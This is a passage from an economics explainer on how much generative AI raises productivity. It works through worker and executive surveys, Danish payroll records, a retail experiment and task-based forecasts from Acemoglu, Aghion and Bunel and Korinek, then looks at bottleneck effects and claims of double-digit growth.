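Other saved hours go into checking AI's work, and the person who checks often isn't the person who saved the time. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what new tasks chatbots had brought them, about 35 percent of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers reported having to detect homework written with AI, and 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI. The main US survey of saved time records zero time saved for everyone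 who doesn't use AI, so it leaves out the hours such teachers lose.

The engineer could also spend the hour improving the same report. About 30 percent of the Danish users spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up. If the client pays a fixed fee, a better report brings in no more revenue, and statisticians will miss the improvement unless their price index accounts for it.

Finally, the firm may have no more work to sell, because only a limited number of bridges are due for inspection. It could employ fewer engineers, which raises its output per worker, but national output rises only once the engineers who leave do useful work elsewhere. It could also cut its prices and win contracts from a rival, whose sales then fall. In both cases, the firm's accounts improve, but national output may not rise.

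### The standard calculation

A quick way to estimate AI's effect on a country's work hours is to multiply three numbers:

Share of hours saved = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × hours saved per hour of use

The best US figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 adults that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track AI at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the week before the survey, and that 6.3 percent of all work hours were spent using it. If users work weeks of average length, they spent about 16 percent of their work hours using AI (6.3 divided by 39.2).

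The total time saved in that quarter was 2.17 percent of all work hours, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That is 0.34 hours for each hour of use, so the full calculation is

0.392 × 0.161 × 0.344 = 0.0217

Among users alone, the saving is about 5.5 percent, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Because the result is the product of the three inputs, an error in any of them changes it in proportion.

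| Input halved | Latest figure | Half of it | Share of all hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.2 percent |
| Share of workers using AI | 39 percent | 20 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Share of users' hours spent using it | 16 percent | 8 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Hours saved per hour of use | 0.34 | 0.17 | 1.1 percent |
| All three | | | 0.3 percent |

The share of workers who use AI is probably the most reliable input, though surveys differ. A Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in February, described in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, found that 28 percent used AI daily or weekly, which would make the saving about 1.6 percent. The hours of use are rougher because workers choose from ranges. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours* reports the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that the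 answers allow.

The saving per hour is the weakest input. Users estimate how many more hours they would have needed last week without AI, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. No bracket covers people whom AI slowed down. Even if one did, METR's programmers would have reported a saving, because they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The survey's saving is 26 percent of the time the work takes without AI (0.34 ÷ 1.34), twice the 13 percent that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found among customer-support workers. Using 13 percent in the calculation gives a total of 0.9 percent, which is a little lower than the 1.1 percent in the table because saving 13 percent of the unaided time is only 0.15 hours per hour of use.

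Turning hours saved into productivity requires a fourth input, the share of saved time that becomes output. People who quote the 2.2 percent as a productivity gain assume this share is 100 percent. But Quality Digest reports that Bick's team converted an earlier estimate, 1.6 percent of hours saved, into a productivity gain of up to 1.3 percent. The same ratio would turn today's 2.2 percent into a gain of at most 1.8 percent.

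The share of hours saved was 1.41 percent at the end of 2024, so it has grown by about half a percentage point a year, but it barely changed in the latest quarter. Doubling the number of users probably wouldn't double the saving. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that if the people AI helps most adopt it first, later adopters will gain less. But experience increases the gains, since people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks.

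### How many workers and firms use AI

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe AI use as "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those involved generative AI. More than 20 percent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent did in only one out of six. No task had a usage rate above 70 percent. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ widely in whether they use AI.

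Researchers who lack survey data often use exposure scores instead, which predict how much AI could help with each job. Depending on the score, these explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. AI companies have records of actual use, but they usually can't see what jobs their users have, and jobs are hard to infer from tasks. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under editing documents, yet only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list editing as a task. Most people who edit do so as part of other work, such as writing a legal brief.

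Estimates of how many firms use AI are much further apart. Goldschlag found figures for 2025 that ranged from 9 to 78 percent of US businesses. The highest comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, and the lowest from the Census Bureau's survey under its old, narrower wording. Under the new wording, the Census figure was just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TechInformed report on a BEA working paper. The new wording explains only part of the growth, since Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share rose by 68 percent in the year before the change.

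| Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms in the Census Bureau survey, spring 2026 | AI in any business function | Just over 21 percent |
| US executives, November 2025 | Any AI technology, including machine learning and robots | 78 percent of firms |
| The same executives | Language models that generate text | 54 percent of firms |
| Customers of Ramp, which manages company expenses, February 2026 | A paid AI product | 48 percent of firms |
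| US workers, spring 2026 | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39 percent of workers |

The Census figure counts a roofing company with five employees the same as a bank with 50,000, and large firms use AI more. The survey behind it has a response rate of only 10 to 15 percent. Many people also use AI without their employer's involvement. In Danish workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots, supply them or offer training, 41 percent of workers had used one for work. An owner answering the Census survey could easily be unaware of such use.

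Most firms that use AI don't use it intensively. In a Census supplement that Goldschlag summarises, 44 percent of the firms using AI said it helped their workers do tasks, while 10 percent used it to replace tasks that workers had done. Of the firms that automated anything, 71 percent had automated only a "small number" of tasks. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent did not use it at all.

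### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four surveys, three of them run by central banks. As many as 80 percent of respondents to paid online surveys of executives can be impostors. The American and British surveys avoid this problem by not paying respondents and by recruiting them by telephone to confirm their positions. Over the past ten years, the sales and employment growth reported in these two surveys has closely followed the national figures.

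On average, 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 percent of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee in the past three years. Yotzov and colleagues estimated the average effect by counting small gains as 2.5 percent, large gains as 7.5 percent, and small and large losses as -2.5 and -7.5 percent. This gave an average gain of 0.29 percent over the three years.

Answers this coarse can miss small gains. An executive whose firm gained half a percent might not detect the gain, and would probably answer "no impact". If every firm in the 89 percent had gained that much, the true average would be about 0.45 percentage points higher, which is more than the measured effect.

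Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average, and by 2.3 percent in the United States. They also expect it to cut employment by 0.7 percent and raise output by 0.8 percent, so about half of the expected productivity gain comes from employing fewer people. British firms expect two-thirds of their cuts to come from hiring fewer people. The whole 1.4 percent would reach GDP only if the people these firms don't hire find work that is just as productive. The executives' past forecasts of their own sales were good, but they have no track record yet in forecasting the effects of AI.

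Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States. The main wave ran from 11 November to 16 December 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026). The executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker. In separate questions, they estimated how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the employment change from the revenue change gives a second measure of AI's effect on productivity. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 percent and cut its employment by 0.2 percent, the implied productivity gain is 1.2 percent.

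Executives' answers about revenue and employment implied a productivity gain of 0.6 percent in 2025 and an expected gain of 1.8 percent in 2026. When asked directly about productivity, they reported a gain of about 1.8 percent for 2025, roughly three times what their revenue and employment answers implied for that year.

Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is delay, since staff are still experimenting and learning, and better work may take time to bring in money. The match between the direct answers for 2025 and the implied gain for 2026 fits that explanation, but it is weak evidence because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. They may overrate AI, as METR's programmers did. Actual revenue for 2026 will be a better test.

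Firms in this survey also spend little on AI. Median planned spending for 2026 was $357 per employee at small firms and $258 at firms with 500 or more workers, about the price of one chatbot subscription per employee. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. Extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the implied gain. Firms that used AI to improve products or reach customers reported larger gains, but using it to cut labour costs had no clear link to productivity.

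Revenue per worker is an imperfect measure of output even when executives report it accurately. It rises when a firm raises its prices or outsources work that its staff used to do. It also rises when a firm takes customers from a competitor, so adding up the gains of successful firms would overstate the gain to the country.

### What payroll records show

Payroll records are accurate about pay and hours but contain nothing about AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to their survey to the Danish government's monthly records of each person's job. They chose 11 occupations where chatbots should help most, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and covered about 7,000 workplaces. They then compared how the pay and hours of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

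Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who didn't use them and weren't encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After its release, pay and hours changed by about the same amount for both groups, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent by the end of 2024. They found no effect on pay even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

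These results show that time savings did not noticeably raise pay, but they don't show whether output rose. An employer may keep the gain as profit, and a salaried worker who finishes early still has the same recorded hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's data on firms' revenue stop in 2022, before the tools arrived. Their pay data end in December 2024, so the study also can't reflect the AI agents people have adopted since.

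Linking the two sources does help with a disagreement over whether AI is reducing young workers' employment. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in records from the US payroll company ADP that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers. The ADP records don't show which employers use AI. In Denmark, employment of young workers also fell in several of the exposed occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of jobs. Some of the rest could still come from employers who cut hiring because they expect AI to take over the work.

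### An experiment that measured sales

Experiments inside firms can measure output directly instead of relying on estimates. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven such experiments at a large cross-border online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. The retailer randomly assigned customers, or products in one experiment, to either its existing service or a version with generative AI. The experiments ranged from about 30,000 to more than 13 million participants.

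The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase. It raised sales by 16.3 percent compared with sales to customers who received an automatic message saying that no service was available. Using AI to interpret search requests in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, or to write product descriptions, raised sales by 2 to 3 percent. AI had no detectable effect in advertising. In total, the four applications that worked brought in $4.60 to $5.20 more per customer a year. Customers bought more often but didn't spend more per purchase, and they didn't return more products or give lower ratings.

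Prices and other inputs stayed the same, so the retailer got more sales from the same resources, apart from the cost of the AI. But about $5 of extra sales adds much less than $5 to the retailer's contribution to GDP. If it spends 80 percent of the price on goods and delivery, for example, its value added rises by $1 before it pays for the AI. The makers of the goods gain too, though customers might otherwise have spent some of the $5 at another shop. The experiment randomly assigned customers within one retailer, so it can't measure how much spending shifted from other shops. Fang and colleagues also warn that competition could cancel the gains if the whole industry adopts AI. Two members of the team were consultants to the retailer and a third was its employee.

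Standard estimates based on hours saved are too low when AI does work that was previously too expensive to do at all. The retailer's chatbot saved no employee time, because no employee had been answering the questions it handled.

### Why the estimates differ

In late 2025, US workers reported saving 2.0 percent of all hours, about seven times the effect on sales per employee that executives reported for the past three years. Small errors in the two surveys could account for most of the difference. If AI saves people 13 percent of their time on a task instead of 26 percent, the workers' figure falls to about 0.9 percent. If the executives who answered "no impact" had each gained half a percent, the executives' figure rises to about 0.7 percent. Neither correction is certain, but making both would nearly close the gap. The surveys therefore can't show how much of the saved time is lost at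 work, because nobody knows how much time workers saved.

Economists would learn more if they could track both AI use and output at the same firms. Goldschlag recommends linking firms' answers to the Census Bureau's questions about AI with state unemployment insurance records. That would show how hiring and employment change at American firms that use AI, in a much larger version of the Danish study. To measure productivity as well, researchers would need each firm's sales, its purchases from other firms, and the hours its staff work.

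## Adding up task gains into a figure for the whole economy

Few data sets show both AI use and output at the same firms, so many forecasts of AI's effect on a country's economy start from the task trials. Forecasters multiply the average saving on a task by the share of the economy's work that they expect AI to do. Economists using this method have published estimates of TFP gains ranging from 0.66 percent over ten years to 13.4 percent over six.

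### Hulten's theorem

The method relies on the economist Charles Hulten's 1978 proof that a cost saving in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the saving times that activity's share of GDP.

Suppose a country produces $100 of goods and services, of which $5 is contract drafting, and AI cuts the cost of drafting by 20 percent. Lawyers can now draft the same contracts for $4, which frees $1 worth of labour and equipment. In a competitive economy, firms hire until the last dollar they spend on labour or equipment brings in a dollar of output, so the freed labour and equipment produce about $1 of something else. The country now makes about $101 of output with the same labour and equipment, which means TFP has risen by about 1 percent (0.05 × 0.20).

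Cheaper contracts also lead clients to order more of them. If clients order 10 percent more, they gain about 5 cents on top of the dollar, because the extra contracts were not quite worth the old price to them. The rule leaves out those 5 cents, which is reasonable for a small saving and less so for a large one.

With many activities, the gains add up:

TFP gain ≈ sum over all activities of (activity's share of GDP × its cost saving)

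An activity that sells to other firms is weighted by its total sales divided by GDP, because cheaper electricity, for example, lowers costs for everyone who buys it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points out that a given fall in cost raises TFP by the same amount whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, though the share of income going to workers differs.

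### The task formula

Nobody knows the saving for every activity, so forecasters use averages:

TFP gain = GDP share of exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour share

A task is exposed if AI could greatly cut the time it takes. Some exposed tasks are still not worth automating, because the system would cost more than the worker. The calculation includes the labour share because the trials measure savings in people's time, which is only part of what a task costs.

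Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

or 6.8 percent, about ten times as much.

Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula to compare 2030 with an economy that never had AI. They use the share of occasions on which people actually do an exposed task with AI, instead of the share of tasks worth automating. They also measure savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.45 means the cost falls to e^(−0.45), or 64 percent of what it was. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios.

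| Input or result | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% (0.30 in logs) | 36% (0.45) | 55% (0.80) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 0.7% in six years | 3.1% in six years | 13.4% in six years |
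| Points of TFP growth a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* calculates the annual rates for the three scenarios and compares the inputs of all three papers. Because the rates are averages, they don't show how late the gains come. In the substantial scenario, almost all of the gain comes after 2027, and TFP growth in the last year is 2.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI.

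Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Korinek paper through its Anthropic Institute. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, two of the paper's five authors, as Anthropic economists. Korinek also lists a post at the University of Virginia in *Transformative AI* (2026), his slides for a Bank of England lecture. The team used Claude as a research and writing assistant and took one of the paper's main inputs from data on how people use Claude. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, outside economists including Daron Acemoglu and Ben Moll commented on a draft, and the company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

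Anthropic benefits if customers and investors expect AI to have large effects, which is a reason to check the extreme scenario most carefully. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and the modest scenario is close to the estimate of Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic.

People often quote the same scenarios' GDP gains, which are much larger, at 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent. When AI does a task outright, a firm spends money on computing equipment instead of wages, so the economy needs more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been. About 3 points of the 8.3 percent come from TFP and the rest from this extra capital, less a small loss from higher unemployment. Comparing the 8.3 percent with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent therefore compares GDP with TFP, and over different periods.

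### Which input matters most

Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is 3.0 times Acemoglu's, their share of tasks worth automating is 2.2 times his, their cost saving is 1.5 times his and their labour share is almost the same. Multiplied together, these ratios give the tenfold gap between the two estimates. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 47 percent of the gap, the share worth automating for 33 percent and the cost saving for 17 percent. Using Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure in Acemoglu's formula raises his result from 0.66 to 2 percent, while using their cost saving instead raises it only to 1 percent. Trials of individual tasks, which receive most of the attention, measure the cost saving and therefore settle little of the disagreement.

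Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could significantly cut the time needed. Gmyrek and colleagues used a similar approach and got 18.5 percent for rich countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues instead rated the abilities that jobs require, and got 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for Britain. Aghion and Bunel chose the 60 percent, which is a share of tasks that they assume is close to the share of GDP. It is also close to the 62.4 percent of American workers who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, so using it comes close to treating all of that work as exposed.

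Newer evidence comes from records of use. Korinek and colleagues rely on Massenkoff and McCrory, who estimated that tasks for which people used Claude substantially in late 2025 take up 14 percent of working time in the whole economy and 22 percent in occupations that consist mostly of cognitive work. These figures understate exposure because they leave out rival models and tasks with little use, and give half weight to use that only assists a worker. Acemoglu's 20 percent now looks low for a whole decade, but nobody has yet observed anything near 60 percent.

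**The share worth automating.** The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images, by Svanberg and colleagues (2024). They calculated that, at the prices of the time, American firms would save money by automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Aghion and Bunel object that a ten-year forecast should not hold prices fixed. The share rises to about 50 percent after ten years if computing costs fall 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year.

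Cost is also a weaker obstacle for language models than for vision. A firm usually has to adapt a vision system to each use, whereas the finance executives in the Baslandze survey planned to spend roughly $300 per employee on AI of every kind in 2026. For language models, it matters more how much work people actually do with them, and estimates of that conflict. Korinek and colleagues start from an estimate that AI is used for 10 percent of exposed work in mid-2026. They took the Census Bureau's share of firms that use AI and lowered it, because those firms use AI for few tasks. With 14 percent of work exposed, their estimate comes to 1.4 percent of all work. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, American workers said they spent 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI. If they are right, AI is already involved in more work than the 4.6 percent (20 percent times 23 percent) that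 Acemoglu allows for after ten years.

Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging two trials, 14 percent for customer support and 40 percent for professional writing. Aghion and Bunel add the GitHub Copilot trial, which Acemoglu considered too narrow, and use 25 percent for customer support because the gain there grew over the first months. Both averages mix increases in output per hour, for customer support, with reductions in time, for the other tasks. Converting all the figures to time saved would lower Aghion and Bunel's average of 40 percent by a percentage point or two.

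The gain for the whole economy may be below 0.66 percent. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that Acemoglu regards this figure as an upper limit, because the trials mostly cover tasks that are easy to learn and check rather than tasks that need judgement in context. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the time people spend checking AI's work a "verification tax", which is higher when a mistake would be more serious.

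The argument for a higher estimate is that models improve. Merali put his finding that each year of model progress cuts task time by 8 percent into Acemoglu's framework and got a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. Besides better models, a gain that large requires AI to do far more of the economy's work. With Acemoglu's other inputs, eliminating the labour cost of every affected task would add only 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535, or 2.5 percent.

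Aghion and Bunel took their labour share of 57 percent from Acemoglu's work. The MIT Stone Center lists the labour share in that work as 53.5 percent, but the difference hardly matters.

Surveys of saved time provide a check on the total because they directly measure the product of the first three inputs. American workers report saving 2.17 percent of all hours. Multiplying that by a labour share of 53.5 percent gives a TFP gain of 1.2 percent, nearly twice what Acemoglu forecasts for ten years. Replacing workers' own estimates with the savings from the customer-support trial lowers the gain to about 0.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply 0.25 to 0.4 percent for mid-2026. All three figures assume that the saved hours become output, which workplace evidence does not establish. Even so, Acemoglu's estimate seems likely to be too low, unless people stop adopting AI or waste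 most of the time it saves.

### Other estimates

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, made a more detailed version of the same calculation in *Miracle or Myth?*. They combined trial results with exposure and likely adoption rates, and used a model of many industries that buy from each other. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The abstract of a later version, reproduced by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year for TFP.

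Arnon and Smetters (2025) of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that forecasts the effects of US policy, use inputs that fall between those of Acemoglu and those of Aghion and Bunel. According to Fruits and Stout, Arnon and Smetters expect AI to affect about 10 percent of American GDP in the short run and 15 percent after two decades, with labour-cost savings rising from 25 to 40 percent. The much-quoted claim that AI will raise world GDP by 7 percent comes from Briggs and Kodnani (2023). It refers to the level of GDP after ten years, and they assume that AI reaches a broad range of occupations.

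A few economists make estimates without task data. In their second estimate, Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8 percent a year before the First World War and 3.1 percent a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electricity. In the United States, it grew 1.4 percent a year before the computer boom and 2.2 percent during it. From these differences, they estimate that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This method includes benefits that the task formula misses, such as those from redesigned factories, but it attributes the whole acceleration to one technology and assumes that AI is as important as electricity or computers.

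Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College Business School estimates AI's effect on productivity by extrapolating from investment in software, data and other intangible assets, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that announced his 2026 talk. His central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

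Most of these estimates therefore lie between about 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same exposure ratings and the same few trials.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's theorem gives no weight to work that nobody did before, because that work had no share of GDP. The online retailer's chatbot did such work, for example, so the formula counts its extra sales as a gain of zero. The formula also leaves out gains from new products, and both omissions make its result too low.

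The formula also adds up savings one task at a time, as though each task stood alone. It counts the time a firm saves by drafting contracts faster with AI. If the firm redesigned its whole process around the tool, it might no longer need some of the meetings and handovers between tasks, but the formula leaves out that saving. Aghion and Bunel note that electric motors brought large gains only after factories rearranged their machines, about thirty years after the invention.

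The theorem can also overstate the gain, because it assumes that freed labour finds equally valuable work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 11.9 percent of workers are unemployed in 2030, and their lost output must be subtracted from the total. Aghion and Bunel add that a few large companies control much of the computing power and data behind AI, and that weak competition could discourage new firms and slow growth.

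**Faster research** is potentially the largest omission. If AI helps scientists and engineers invent things, productivity could keep growing after every firm has adopted the tools. Neither Acemoglu's headline figure nor Aghion and Bunel's includes this effect. Korinek and colleagues include it but find a surprisingly small effect. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

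They assume that research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI, so AI raises research only in proportion to GDP. New ideas also become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. In the model, which uses an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, a lasting 1 percent increase in research produces only 0.35 percent more ideas in the long run. In the extreme scenario, AI raises research by 0.28 in logs, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of that increase takes decades.

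The researchers call this result a likely lower bound. In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI itself. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, which the model includes only through its assumptions about how much AI saves. More than one outside reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

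### When one task becomes free

The formula's main weakness for large savings is that an activity's share of GDP changes as its cost falls. Suppose a country only builds houses, and every house needs a fixed amount of design, which is 20 percent of the cost, and construction, which is 80 percent. If AI makes design free, the designers become builders, construction gets 100 hours of labour for every 80 it got before, and the country builds 25 percent more houses. Further improvements in design cannot add more houses, because construction is now the entire cost.

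The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, spending shifts towards the parts where it does not, and those parts then limit overall growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings, in which writing 100 times faster might only double output. This happens if writing is half of all costs and people want essays and buildings in fixed proportions.

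Buyers are usually more flexible than that. If design is cheap, they may choose a better-designed house with less floor space. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly buyers shift towards whatever becomes relatively cheaper. At zero, they always buy the two in fixed proportions. At one, they buy so much more of the cheaper thing that its share of spending never falls. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. If c is the new cost of design as a fraction of the old cost, the cost of a house at that elasticity falls to

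(0.8 + 0.2 × √c)²

of what it was. When design is free, this is 0.64, so the same resources produce 1 ÷ 0.64, or 1.56 times as much. The table shows the percentage rise in output at each elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Design 10% cheaper | Design at half the cost | Design at a hundredth of the cost | Design free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0 | 11 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 13 | 49 | 56 |
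| 1 (constant spending shares) | 2.1 | 15 | 151 | No limit |

For the smallest saving, Hulten's theorem gives a gain of 2 percent (20 percent times 10 percent), which is almost exactly right at every elasticity. The results for different elasticities still differ by only a few points when the cost falls by half, but when it falls to a hundredth, the largest result is six times the smallest. Acemoglu's estimate therefore hardly depends on the elasticity, because its savings are small. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent, close to the 13.4 percent from the full model, which allows for bottlenecks. Forecasts of far larger gains depend heavily on the elasticity.

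Economists do not know it well. The 0.5 goes back to Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below one to above one, and Jones and Tonetti, who measured how much automation has contributed to past American growth, assume a value below 0.5. Korinek and colleagues also apply 0.5 to the same task done in two ways, so in their model a contract reviewed by AI is a poor substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer. Their model therefore probably overstates bottlenecks.

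The remaining bottleneck is often human work on AI's output, such as the reviewing that limited how much time GDPval's experts could save. Frey draws on Catalini, Hui and Wu, who argue that once AI makes the work nearly free, output depends on how much people can check and take responsibility for. He gives the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion with invented citations that opposing lawyers discovered.

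People who expect faster growth reply that bottlenecks shift. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey points out that when one task holds back the rest, firms have an intense incentive to improve it. He objects to models in which new ideas help every task equally, because inventors would concentrate on the bottleneck. In the example, that would mean a rush to build construction robots. Coey's argument establishes that firms have this incentive, but not how quickly they would improve the task. A checking step could survive very good technology if the law requires a person to sign.

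### Forecasts of 4 and of 15 percent growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could raise economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think rates above 10 percent are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They cite a table of published forecasts kept by Cunningham (2025) as evidence that double-digit predictions are common among people who work in AI. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year is near the bottom of that table.

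They recommend thinking about the level of income before the growth rate. At 2 percent a year, about the normal rate for the United States, an economy is 1.3 times its present size after 15 years. At 4.7 percent it is twice as large, at 10 percent about four times as large, and at 15 percent about eight times as large. Someone who hesitates to predict an economy eight times as large by 2041 should not predict 15 percent annual growth until then.

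Ten years of growth at their baseline of 4 to 5 percent would leave GDP 21 to 34 percent above what it would have been at 2 percent. The top of that range is close to the 32 percent gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, though it would take ten years instead of six. In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent in 2030, so Anthropic's own middle case is much closer to Moll and Imas than to Amodei. Growth reaches 15.4 percent only in the last year of the extreme scenario. The model stops in 2030, largely because it leaves out robots and so doesn't cover physical work.

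Moll and Imas agree that economic theory permits explosive growth. Normally each additional machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to run the machines. If AI and robots did all the work, that limit would disappear, and growth would depend on how fast the economy could build more machines:

growth = share of GDP invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

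In Korinek and colleagues' model, capital is worth 3.5 years of GDP without AI, so each dollar of capital corresponds to about 29 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. A fully automated economy with these figures that invested 25 percent of its output would grow by only 2 percent a year. If machines produced twice as much per dollar and the country invested 35 percent, it would grow by 15 percent a year. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee rapid growth, but it makes rapid growth possible if machines also produce more per dollar and people invest heavily.

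In some models, automating only some tasks can be enough for very fast growth. With the default settings in *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. Epoch AI notes that the timing depends on how strongly tasks hold each other back, the same uncertain number as in the housing example.

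Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues start from AI doing 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, and the extreme scenario needs 30 percent by 2030.
- People must keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap. Spending could shift instead to personal care, land or messy jobs that resist automation.
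- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and the model leaves out any fall in demand that might follow.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology itself advances explosively.

Meeting one of these five conditions can make others more likely. AI that could automate research would presumably also speed up robot design, and so the automation of physical work. Multiplying the conditions' individual probabilities would therefore understate the chance of rapid growth. The first two conditions still seem the hardest to meet within a decade, because they depend on how fast firms change and what people want to buy, as well as on what models can do.

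The task formula gives a rough idea of what it would take to reach Amodei's lower figure. Ten years of growth at 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent would make GDP about 2.1 times as large as without AI. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises a little more than twice as much as TFP in logarithms. At the same ratio, this GDP gain would require TFP to rise by about 40 percent. For the formula to produce that, AI would have to do all of the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, at about 60 percent lower cost. This estimate ignores bottlenecks, which would raise the requirement, and robots and faster research, which would lower it.

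Moll and Imas think some forecasters expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed work a great deal. They have also bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. That is an easier claim than the one they argue for, because a year of 12 percent growth would contradict their forecast without losing them the bet.

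## Looking for AI in national productivity statistics

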